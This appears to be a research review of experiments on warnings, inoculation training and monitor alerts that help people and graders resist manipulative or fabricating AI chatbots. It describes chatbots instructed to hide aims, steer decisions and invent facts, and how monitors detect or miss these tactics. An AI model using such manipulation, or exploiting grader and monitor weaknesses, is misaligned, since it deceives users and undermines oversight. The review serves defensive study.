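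Other results suggest a small or narrow benefit. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of inoculation studies, found that training improved people's discernment of credible content by 0.20 standard deviations but did not reliably reduce their intention to share misinformation. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation focused on accuracy improved people's judgments of false statements against climate action by 0.11 standard deviations. Their judgments of true statements on either side, and of false statements in favor of climate action, stayed practically the same.

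### When spotting a technique doesn't reveal the truth

In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) measured the ability to spot manipulation separately from the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, which most earlier tests had combined. Their five studies, with 7,286 people, used headlines based on real true and false news, with and without emotional manipulation. An inoculation video helped people spot the manipulation but not tell true headlines from false ones. Adding a reminder to think about accuracy improved their truth judgments, because they believed true headlines more.

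How the test items were written helps reconcile the conflicting findings. In many inoculation studies, the researchers wrote the false items and built a manipulation technique into each one, so anyone who recognizes the technique also identifies the falsehood. Simchon and colleagues could therefore be right that training helps people tell true from false on items like these, while Pennycook and colleagues are right that the skill doesn't carry over to sets of headlines that include manipulative true ones and calm false ones.

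It doesn't explain the disagreement over *Bad News* itself, because the Victoria teams modeled their false tweets on those of an earlier *Bad News* study and still found no improvement. Sample size may explain part of it. Based on Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's published figures, the 95% confidence interval around their difference of 0.08 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so their reanalysis can't rule out a modest improvement that a larger analysis might detect. To settle the question, an independent team would need to run a large experiment with realistic true and false items.

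Graders may already have an advantage because their instructions ask them to judge accuracy, which could act like the reminder in the experiments by Pennycook and colleagues. But an instruction that graders read once and then see every day may not focus their attention as well as a fresh reminder does.

### How quickly protection fades

Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people to test how long inoculation lasts. Some participants received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives the effect of each kind of training in standard deviations. The rows report different outcomes, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

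| Training | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one climate claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

About half of the text's effect disappeared within eight days, and the game's effect fell even faster. Forgetting usually follows this pattern, with most of the loss coming early. The video kept more of its effect in the experiment shown here, but Maertens and colleagues also report that video effects lost significance within two weeks without a booster.

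This experiment measured only ratings of misleading posts, so the *Bad News* effect that faded may have been partly suspicion. In an earlier *Bad News* experiment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed, players were more suspicious right after the game but not nine weeks later.

In all three formats, people who remembered more of the training resisted misinformation better. The video experiment also compared three boosters. A month after the original training, people who had been taught again how to spot emotional language had an advantage of 0.44 standard deviations over untrained people. For people who had rewatched the original video, the advantage was 0.25. The third booster was a video that reminded people that misinformation was a threat but didn't repeat the lesson. Their advantage was 0.26, hardly more than the 0.23 for people who had no booster. The threat video also didn't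 increase people's motivation to defend themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether greater motivation would have helped.

This suggests that a short refresher on what to look for would help graders more than a stern reminder that AI can mislead them. Since most forgetting happens early, the first refresher should probably come within a week or two. Quizzes may help too, because Maertens and colleagues found signs that testing people on the material preserved the effect.

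The Instagram study by van der Linden and colleagues reports much longer protection. They showed their yoga video to UK users aged 18 to 34, then used Instagram's quiz feature to ask which manipulation technique a headline used. One to ten days after the video, 59.6% of the trained group answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, so the gap still exceeded 20 percentage points.

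There are several reasons to doubt that a 19-second video had such a lasting effect. Instagram's advertising tools did not allow true random assignment. Only people who watched at least half of the video could enter the trained group, and only about 1% of users shown the poll answered it. The most interested users may therefore have been overrepresented, especially at the follow-up, when far fewer trained users responded. The poll also used a single headline with two possible answers. It included no honest headlines, so it couldn't show whether trained users had started to see manipulation in those too.

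### Training delivered by chatbots

A chatbot can adapt the training to each person and make them practice their replies. Szabó and colleagues built one named Forty, based on GPT-4o, that debates people and guides them toward refuting weak arguments against a true health claim. They tested 65 people, each on four topics. Participants trained with the chatbot on one topic, read about another, researched and wrote a refutation for a third, and got no training on the fourth. For each topic, they then read a persuasive five-paragraph text that attacked the true claim and misused citations to support false statements.

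People resisted the attack better after training with the chatbot than after reading or writing, once the analysis adjusted for their initial susceptibility. Szabó and colleagues call this advantage "nuanced," and the experiment was small. The attack came immediately after the training, so the experiment didn't measure how long the protection lasts.

A much larger experiment found that conversation had little advantage over reading. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, studied 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 presidential election and reached 4,385 of them again afterward. An AI wrote material refuting rumors about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls. People either read this material as an article or discussed it with a chatbot, while a control group received AI-written material on related topics, such as making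 a plan to vote. Everyone then read published articles that made the misleading claims, for example that thousands of noncitizens had voted in Nevada.

Both formats reduced confidence in the rumors immediately and after the election, and the cheaper articles worked about as well as the chatbot. Because only 10% of people read the articles, the experiment could have missed a small difference. The training also reduced confidence in rumors it hadn't covered, which fits McGuire's claim of wider protection. But the two main outcomes, belief in false rumors and trust in elections, don't show whether trained people would still believe a true report of an election problem.

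A chatbot that gives people the right answers may teach them very little. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, had 67 people judge real and fake news over a month and discuss their judgments with an AI that argued for the correct answer. Accuracy improved by 21% on average while the AI was helping. On new items without help, however, people were 15.3% less accurate in the fourth week than at the start. Some of this decline could come from harder items, the reverse of the problem in the *Go Viral!* follow-up. Still, the study gives no sign that people learned to do the task themselves. A developer who wants a chatbot to train graders should have the graders find the errors themselves, then test them without the chatbot.

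### Learning from being fooled

People may ignore training because they think it is meant for someone more gullible. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), using advertisements that relied on authority figures. They taught students to trust an authority only if that person was a real expert on the product. After the lesson, advertisements with fake experts became less persuasive and advertisements with real ones became more persuasive. Suspicion alone couldn't explain this pattern, which a defense for graders should also produce.

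In a further experiment, one version of the lesson told students that they were vulnerable to such tricks. Another had them judge an advertisement, then pointed out that its expert was a fake and that anyone who had found it convincing had been fooled. Students who were only told that they were vulnerable gained little resistance. The training worked mainly for those who saw that they had been fooled.

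Komissarov similarly claims that a student who has been fooled by a fact an AI invented resists better than one who has only heard that AI invents facts. The claim rests on informal observations from teaching, not an experiment.

Developers could apply the idea by giving new graders a persuasive wrong answer, recording their verdict, and then revealing the error. Suitable examples should be easy to find, since AI arguments for wrong answers misled many people in the quiz by Liu and colleagues. The training should also include correct answers that look doubtful, so that graders see when they reject correct answers as well as when they accept wrong ones. Personnel psychologists already use practice ratings with feedback to train people who assess job performance.

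Being fooled probably won't teach graders to resist persuasion unless they also learn a rule for telling good answers from bad ones. Students in the advertising experiments learned how to recognize a legitimate expert. A grader who learns only that a fluent answer was wrong might start distrusting all fluent answers. It's also uncertain whether the lesson would last once the grader returns to work without an answer key.

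### Training against AI persuaders

Researchers have barely begun to test inoculation against AI persuasion in live conversation. In February 2026, Komissarov still described the idea as untested. The tutorial by Fan and colleagues came close to a test, since people talked with persuasive chatbots afterwards, but it didn't present a weakened persuasive argument and refute it. The AI Watchdog experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues is a more direct test because it included prebunking as well as alerts during the conversation.

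Even good training in spotting manipulative techniques may not help much against an AI that persuades with plausible facts. The chatbots in the conspiracy and British policy experiments relied mainly on facts, so people trained to notice scapegoating or frightening language would have found little of either.

The effect of training depends heavily on which answers use the technique. The evaluator in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. Suppose training makes them reject half of the answers that use a particular technique and that they would otherwise have accepted. Suppose also that the technique is equally common among the answers they would have accepted and the ones they would have rejected. If 60% of wrong answers use it, the share of wrong answers they accept falls to 50% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 35%.

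| Wrong answers using the technique | Correct answers using the technique | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Accuracy, half of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 10% | 86% | 35% | 75% |
| 40% | 40% | 72% | 40% | 66% |
| 5% | 5% | 88% | 49% | 70% |

Training graders to resist a persuasion technique helps when the technique appears mostly in wrong answers. If it is equally common in correct answers, training makes graders less accurate. When the AI hardly uses the technique, training makes almost no difference. Before training graders, a developer should count how often each technique appears in correct and wrong answers from the model they will judge. The developer may need to repeat the count when the model changes.

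Training about specific claims would avoid this problem, and Maertens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which it had larger effects than training about techniques. But a developer who already knew which claims were false would need a grader less.

It may be more useful to teach graders to check evidence than to recognize suspicious wording. Graders trained this way would not need to distrust every answer that cites evidence, because checking would separate real quotations from invented ones. A true but selective argument is harder to catch, since every quotation in it would pass the check and the grader would have to notice what was missing. Checking also takes time, so the training would need to teach graders which quotations matter most to the answer.

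## Do warnings work better during the conversation?

People forget much of their training within weeks, and they have to recall the rest at the right moment. An in-conversation warning avoids both problems by appearing next to the message it concerns. A separate program, called a monitor, reads the conversation and alerts the person when a message uses a manipulative tactic or when the AI seems to be steering them. In three experiments from 2026, alerts reduced an AI's influence, by more than half in two of them. But the largest reduction came from alerts that no outside monitor could have produced. In the only experiment that also tested an honest AI, alerts discouraged some people from following good advice.

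### One alert, from detection to display

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, in which the monitor appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat window. Participants planned a trip to Paris with a chatbot instructed to use a manipulative tactic at certain turns. At the sixth turn, the chatbot compared two real hotels. It described Hotel A warmly in two or three sentences, calling it "a boutique gem," and Hotel B in one plain sentence, although Hotel A had lower Google ratings and cost more.

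The software sent the participant's message and the chatbot's reply to another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, along with definitions of five tactics. Brand bias, for example, was defined by an obvious imbalance, such as several sentences for one option and only one for the other. The model returned the name of the tactic, and the dog barked. A box showed the suspected tactic and a question, written for that exchange, inviting the participant to think again. The participant could close the box, continue, and choose a hotel.

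The alert didn't recommend either hotel, but participants could look up both on Google. Half of the people without a monitor chose Hotel A, compared with 13% of those who got alerts like this one.

### How the experiments differ

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested DISARM, an interface that labels and explains manipulative replies. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), a second AI watched the conversation and sent the person private advice.

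| | DISARM | AI Watchdog | Second-AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 488 in two groups | 150 in five groups | 120, with four conversations each |
| Source of the alerts | The manipulative chatbot's own plan | A separate AI reading the text | A separate AI reading the text |
| Content | The tactic, the phrase and the hidden aim | The suspected tactic and a question | A short warning and a recommended action |
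| What researchers measured | Change in belief (0–100 scale) | Manipulative recommendations followed | Decisions that matched the AI's hidden aim |
| Without alerts → with alerts | 15.3 → 3.3 points | 71.7% → 53.7% | 65.4% → 30.4% |
| Honest AI for comparison | No | No | Yes |

The experiments measured different outcomes, so these results don't show which system works best. A belief can shift by several points without changing a decision. The AI Watchdog comparison also had only 30 people per group, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about 8 to 28 percentage points, based on the published averages and spreads.

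### Alerts with inside information

Participants in the DISARM experiment chose a topic, such as whether to trust companies with their data, and sent a chatbot seven to ten messages. The chatbot had instructions to move them toward a harmful belief and to hide that aim. After its third reply, people in the DISARM group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. A small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. If they clicked the reply, the interface highlighted the manipulative phrase, explained how it might affect them, and described the hidden aim it might serve.

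DISARM could do this because the chatbot had to plan each reply before writing it, choosing at most one tactic and one aim, and the interface displayed that plan. Smith and colleagues wanted to test the alerts without depending on a detector's accuracy, but they acknowledge that nobody will have such a plan outside the laboratory.

They also tried detecting tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11, barely better than chance. The 12-point reduction (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3, after adjusting for topic) therefore shows what alerts might achieve if a system could detect the tactics reliably.

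Even that may overstate how well warnings during the conversation worked. After the conversation, just before people rated their belief again, the interface showed them a full summary of the chatbot's tactics and hidden aims. Part of the effect may come from this summary. Some people may also have reported less change than they felt, because they now knew which way the chatbot had been pushing.

And since every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, the results can't show what DISARM would do to someone receiving honest advice.

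### Does the timing matter?

The 78% reduction in the DISARM experiment is larger than the reduction of about half that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr achieved with a one-time disclosure before the chat. But the two experiments used different chatbots, topics and warnings, so the timing may not explain the gap. AI Watchdog allows a closer comparison because it tested advance briefings and live alerts on the same tasks. Each participant had 28 exchanges with the chatbot, 10 of them scripted to be manipulative, and could flag any message that seemed suspicious.

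| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative recommendations followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the five tactics | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alerts differed significantly from no help (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). Both briefings came close (p = 0.073). This doesn't show that alerts work better than briefings, because with groups this small, the gap between 60.0% and 53.7% could easily be due to chance. A larger experiment might find that both help.

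The DISARM experiment provides some evidence for early disclosure. At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do. Among people who had chatted without alerts, willingness to act on its advice then fell from 4.24 to 3.63 on a seven-point scale. But they were still more willing than the DISARM group had been before this explanation (3.23). Learning about the manipulation afterwards seems to have helped less than being alerted during the chat, though the DISARM group had also received more detailed information.

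Showing a notice at the right moment isn't enough. The "Sponsored" labels in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* were on screen while people chose their books, yet had no significant effect. A warning can also come too early. In interviews about a prototype of DISARM, some people said the first warning appeared before they had finished reading the reply it referred to, so Smith and colleagues delayed it. They also removed a detailed side panel that most people had ignored.

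### Making people respond before they proceed

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the alerts requiring a written reply would work best. This technique, known as cognitive forcing, interrupts a person's automatic response to make them think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. For example, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

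Requiring written replies had no detectable benefit. People who had to write them followed 63.0% of the manipulative recommendations, which was not significantly different from people who had no help or who saw dismissible alerts. Composing a reply may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, but the researchers did not measure attention. People could also meet the requirement without thinking, because the software accepted a reply of any length or content.

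Earlier results are mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes a study in which asking people to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced their overreliance on the AI. The most effective versions also tended to be the most frustrating. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric risk decisions in which none of three kinds of cognitive forcing reduced a biased AI's influence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in human decisions, adds that cognitive forcing can even make people defer more to a machine, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

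The successes came mostly from experiments on single decisions, which resemble grading more than a long chat does. In some of those experiments, people had to commit to their own judgment before they saw the AI's. A grader could do the same by writing down an answer before reading the AI's argument, so cognitive forcing could still help graders even though it failed in AI Watchdog. But graders who do this for hundreds of answers a week might come to treat it as a formality.

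### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

In the AI Watchdog experiment, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages. The briefed groups flagged the most, but the group with dismissible alerts resisted manipulation best. The alert groups may have flagged few messages because they saw little need to flag one that had already triggered an alert.

People in the dismissible-alert group received about 13 alerts each. But when asked afterwards to rate the presence of manipulative tactics on a seven-point scale, they averaged 3.12, not significantly different from the 3.51 in the group without alerts.

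Recognizing a tactic also didn't guarantee that participants would resist it. They most often flagged messages in which the chatbot claimed human experiences, such as remembering the smell of bread, but they still followed 73.3% of the recommendations in those messages. They flagged only 4.0% of flattering messages and followed 77.0% of the recommendations in them. People who scored higher on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more messages but were no less likely to follow the chatbot's recommendations.

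DISARM made people much more aware of the manipulation. They rated their trust in the chatbot's intentions at 3.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.02 in the control group. Even so, they showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They argued with the chatbot's claims in 28.4%, challenged its motives in 4.6%, and asked for sources or proof in only 1.1%. People who resisted in fewer messages also changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.28), but this may be because they were easier to persuade in the first place.

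The alerts also did not make people less confident in their final belief. Confidence rose by about 11 points out of 100 in both groups.

### What false alarms cost

Wachowiak and colleagues gave each participant four decisions to discuss with an AI: whom to hire, which business plan to present, where to invest, and which computer files a coding assistant could access. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden aim, such as selling a fund with high broker fees. In the other two, it was honest. Some participants also received private notes from a second AI, which was instructed to stay silent unless it saw clear signs of manipulation, such as false urgency or growing pressure after a refusal.

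With the second AI watching, successful steering fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file task and 38 in the business task. The 19-point fall in the hiring task was not statistically significant. When the AI was honest, good decisions fell by an average of 8.6 points.

The honest investment adviser, for example, recommended a fund called Anchor, which had the best expected return. The second AI warned that the adviser was "consistently emphasizing Anchor" and asking leading questions. In the hiring task, the second AI often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Other changes did less harm. People who refused the coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to share the specific files it needed. In the business task, the second AI's notes helped people make good decisions more often.

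Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is manipulative. If q is the share of manipulative conversations, and a steered decision is as bad as a lost good one, alerts help on balance when

35.0 × q > 8.6 × (1 − q)

which means when q is above about 20%. Half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative, so the alerts came out well ahead. If only 50 in 1,000 were, the alerts would prevent about 18 bad decisions and cost about 82 good ones. The threshold is rough, because 240 honest conversations are too few to measure an 8.6-point loss precisely.

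AI Watchdog's detector has a similar problem. In the group with dismissible alerts, it caught about 8.7 of the 10 scripted tactics per person but also raised about 4.1 alerts on the other 18 messages. Nearly a third of its alerts were therefore on unscripted messages. A few of these may have been right, since the chatbot could use a tactic without a script, but most were probably false, because human coders found tactics in only 2% of the unscripted messages they checked.

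A grader would probably see a higher share of false alerts. If a detector with the same error rates checked 1,000 answers, 100 of them misleading, it would flag 87 of the misleading answers and about 200 of the good ones. About seven in ten alerts would then be false. Graders who knew this might start ignoring the alerts, and graders who didn't might reject many good answers.

### Trusting a second AI

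People who rely on a monitor are trusting one AI to judge another, and they may follow it even when it is wrong. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool for examining fallacious texts, cites a study in which people tended to adopt an AI's credibility ratings of posts even when the AI was wrong and they had been right. The tool therefore avoids verdicts on whether a text is true and helps readers reach their own. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call a monitor "a second layer of persuasion" and want independent auditors to check it, because a company could use the same design to steer people.

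Participants in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues trusted the second AI, rating it 3.9 out of 5. Their trust was mostly well placed, even though the second AI (Gemini 2.5 Flash) was weaker than the one it was monitoring (Gemini 3 Flash). This result matters for grading because developers will want people to judge models that are more capable than any monitor they fully trust.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the people making decisions. Without an adviser, the manipulative AI succeeded 34.7% of the time. With an adviser no more capable than the model it was protecting, the rate fell to 13.5%, and with one as capable as the manipulator it fell to 10.8%. The weaker adviser provided most of the benefit of the stronger one. This may be because it is easier to notice that someone is pushing a bad option than to push it convincingly, especially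 if the information needed to reject it is already available.

The simulations probably overstate the protection, because the models followed the adviser's warnings more closely than people did. The protection also depends on the adviser being right. The manipulator's success rate was 23 points higher when the adviser could send only a notice of risk than when it could explain its warning, but explanations can also make a false alarm more convincing. In the main simulations, advisers reduced good outcomes with an honest AI by 14.8 points.

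In some tasks, the second AI exposed manipulation and also gave advice about the answer. For example, it told one investor to stick to the calculation that favored the best fund. The experiment had no group that received a second opinion with no mention of manipulation, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the warnings.

### Alerts on a finished answer

Many graders read a single finished answer, so they can't ask the AI for evidence or tell it to stop pushing. It also matters less whether they are warned before or during the exchange, because a monitor can read the whole answer before they see it. Unlike a general warning, an alert can still mark a specific passage, so a grader with three minutes could start there instead of suspecting every sentence equally.

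*VIGIL* (2026) describes a browser extension that scans existing text for language that may trigger cognitive biases and prompts readers to slow down before they judge whether a claim is true. But factually correct text can also contain such language, so a flagged passage isn't necessarily wrong.

A mark also doesn't reliably show where people are being influenced. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), the source of DISARM's list of tactics, measured belief changes in 1,035 people who discussed everyday questions with a chatbot, then applied existing methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations. Whether one method found any manipulative strategy was almost uncorrelated with how far people's beliefs moved (about −0.02). Its rating of overall persuasiveness was only slightly more correlated, at 0.14.

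For grading, it may be more useful to mark claims that a person can check. In the open-access example, a program could have searched the article for the invented quotations and shown the grader that they weren't there. The grader could repeat the search, so they wouldn't need a theory of manipulation or have to trust another AI's opinion. The search would still miss selective quotations, and a grader might assume that an unmarked answer is sound.

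Alerts could have a stronger effect when graders compare two answers. Unlike a general warning, an alert on only one answer gives them a reason to prefer the other. This could reverse a mistaken preference if the alert is correct, or make them choose the worse answer if it is false.

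## Do warnings, labels or training make graders of AI answers more accurate?

In one experiment, a short notice led people to rate false AI answers as less accurate, while their ratings of true answers barely changed. This is the strongest evidence for warning graders. In other experiments, people who knew that an AI could be wrong still made mistakes by following it. They were more accurate when given evidence they could check, and sometimes when given an argument for the other answer. But those experiments did not include people who used the AI without a notice, so they can't show how much the notice helped.

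### When suspicion cancels out

Many graders compare two answers and choose the one they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a warning or an AI-authorship label that takes one point off both scores doesn't change it.

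Suppose a grader's score for an answer is its quality plus w times its persuasiveness, where w is the weight the grader gives, knowingly or not, to persuasive writing. Suppose also that a plain, correct answer has a quality of 2 and a persuasiveness of 0, and a polished, wrong answer has a quality of 1 and a persuasiveness of 1.5.

| Defense | Score of correct answer | Score of wrong answer | Correct answer wins |
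|---|---|---|---|
| None (w = 1) | 2 | 2.5 | 38% |
| One point off both answers (w = 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Half the weight on persuasiveness (w = 0.5) | 2 | 1.75 | 56% |
| No weight on persuasiveness (w = 0) | 2 | 1 | 73% |

The grader starts to favor the correct answer once w falls below two thirds. Giving quality more weight would have a similar effect. If quality counted double and w stayed at 1, the correct answer would score 4 against 3.5 and win 62% of the time. So a warning helps with comparisons only if it reduces the weight of persuasiveness relative to quality.

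Even that can reduce accuracy, because the more persuasive answer is sometimes the correct one. Suppose the correct answer has a persuasiveness of 1.5 and the wrong one has 0. Halving w then lowers the correct answer's chance of winning from 92% to 85%. With these numbers, halving w raises accuracy by 18 percentage points when the wrong answer is more persuasive and lowers it by 7 when the correct one is. Overall accuracy falls if the more persuasive answer is correct in more than about 72% of pairs.

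When a grader marks answers right or wrong one at a time, taking a point off every answer simply raises the grader's criterion for marking one right, because there is no second answer with the same penalty to cancel it out.

To find out whether a warning makes graders more accurate, researchers need answers they know to be right or wrong. Agreement with other graders is a poor substitute. In Wu's study, people agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs of responses only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

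### A notice that lowered ratings of false answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment in which a warning came closest to improving judgment. GPT-3.5 answered general-knowledge questions truthfully, then rewrote each answer with subtle or obvious fabrications. For one question, the truthful answer was "white," the subtle fabrication was "pale violet hue," and the obvious one was "a brilliant shade of neon green," with a mention of a secret kept by space agencies.

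Each of 419 people in the United States read 18 questions and answers, six of each kind, and rated the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5. About half saw every answer with a notice modeled on ChatGPT's own: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

| Answer | Average rating without notice | Average rating with notice |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
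| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The notice significantly lowered ratings of both kinds of false answer but not of true ones (p = 0.67). The gap between true and subtly false answers grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points, and the gap between true and obviously false ones grew from 1.42 to 1.70. This result is better than expected from earlier research, because the general warning about social media that Clayton and colleagues studied also lowered belief in true headlines.

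Warned people still missed most of the subtle fabrications. They rated 31.8% of these fabrications as inaccurate, compared with 25.3% without the warning. For obvious fabrications, the figures were 57.4% with the warning and 48.4% without it.

People could also like, dislike or share an answer, as ChatGPT's users can. With the notice, the share of answers they disliked rose from 26.6% to 30.8%, and the increase came from false answers. The notice had no significant effect on likes, and averaged over both groups, people liked about half of the subtly false answers. A developer who trained an AI mainly on likes would therefore get little benefit from the notice, even though it changed what people believed.

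Graders may not show the same result. Two thirds of the answers were false, a far higher share than a grader of a good model would see. Many of the fabrications were strange enough to seem suspicious, and none came from an AI that had learned what persuades people. Nahar and colleagues also suggest that their participants may have been unusually good at spotting falsehoods, since a warning can't help people who lack the knowledge to act on it.

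Higham and colleagues' criticism of rating gaps as a measure also applies here. Ratings of true answers held steady, which is evidence against graders simply becoming more suspicious, but the area under the ROC curve would be a better test.

### Knowing that the AI is sometimes wrong

A notice can also tell graders roughly how reliable an AI is. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they guessed an answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got three of each person's four right.

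People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversations, but that was still significantly below the AI's 75%. They would have done better by copying the AI's direct answer every time.

People gave the AI's wrong answers only modestly less credit than its right ones. They ended up with the correct answer in 72 of 192 cases (38%) when the AI's direct answer was wrong, and about 82% of the time when it was right, judging from the published totals for the latter. If following the AI counts as accepting its answer, people only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (d′ of about 0.6) and leaned toward accepting them (c of about −0.6).

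Even the 72 successes overstate how often people caught the AI's errors. In 20 of them, the AI switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, people found contradictions in what it said or pieced the answer together from several questions, so their questioning exposed about a fifth of the AI's errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work poorly against an AI that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

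Half of the participants first read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers. They moved less toward the AI's preferred answer than the other participants did, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned to compare accuracy on just those questions, so that result needs repeating. Across all questions, the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy, partly because the AI was wrong on only one question in four.

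People had much more time in the second study. Researchers hired 106 freelancers through Upwork, paid them at least $17.50 per question, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. For a question about translating "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, the list included looking up the two verbs that distinguished the answers.

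The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it 74%, again about what they would have scored by accepting every answer. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias may explain this, since people who have read a good argument for an answer are likely to look for support and recognize it when they find it.

Deferring to this AI was reasonable, because a grader who can't tell which answers are wrong does best by accepting all of them, as long as most are right. The wording "correct most of the time" also gave graders a reason to trust the AI. A blunter warning might have reduced deference, though it wouldn't necessarily have improved accuracy.

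### A consistently wrong adviser

Jones and colleagues used a notice without that reassurance. They told people that "The advisor may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. People who never learned the right answers still relied on accurate and inaccurate advisers about equally. In one experiment with 128 students, the AI used the last conversation to argue against the student's answer to a question the student was unsure about. It persuaded 89% of the students it had steered wrongly in all four earlier conversations, and 90% of those it had steered correctly.

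In a matching experiment, other students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Even after seeing the adviser fail four times in a row, 61% accepted its answer to the fifth question. They rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, so they recognized that it was unreliable.

The researchers also pooled their experiments to see whether AI advisers persuade people more easily of true answers than of false ones. Arguing for the truth made the AI about 17 percentage points more persuasive with people who had been 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point more persuasive with people who had been 50% confident. Arguments for right and wrong answers thus seem about equally convincing to people with no firm view, and extra suspicion would make them resist both.

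This suggests that warnings will help least on questions too hard for graders to answer alone, which is where developers most need help. Confidence doesn't fully protect people either, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate to begin with, but no harder to persuade.

### A warning beside every verdict

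In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. Some had help from another AI, which searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Raters specially trained in fact-checking supplied the correct answers.

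The helper was more accurate than the people overall, so the researchers concentrated on 280 sentences where its confidence was low. It was right on only 60.5% of these. There were ten groups of about 70 people. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the helper's output.

All raters who had help were also warned repeatedly. The tutorial said that the helper was still learning and that raters should be critical of its output. A note above the output told them to be careful because the information could be misleading, and each verdict came with the words "could be incorrect."

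| What raters saw | Accuracy when the helper's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row. Despite the warnings, raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did much worse than unassisted raters when the helper was wrong. This loss offset most of their gain when the helper was right, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better than without help. Search results and quotations alone did improve overall accuracy (p = 0.023).

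Signal detection theory separates how well raters distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones (d′) from how readily they agree with the helper (c, where lower values mean more agreement). For these rough estimates, a rater "accepts" the helper's verdict whenever their own judgment matches it, whether or not they have seen it. d′ is 0.85 for people without help, 1.18 for those who saw the quotations, and 0.95 for those who also saw the reasoning and verdicts. The corresponding values of c are −0.14, −0.23 and −0.60. Quotations mainly improved discrimination, while the reasoning and verdicts mainly made raters more willing to agree.

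In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their judgments right. When the helper was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted raters.

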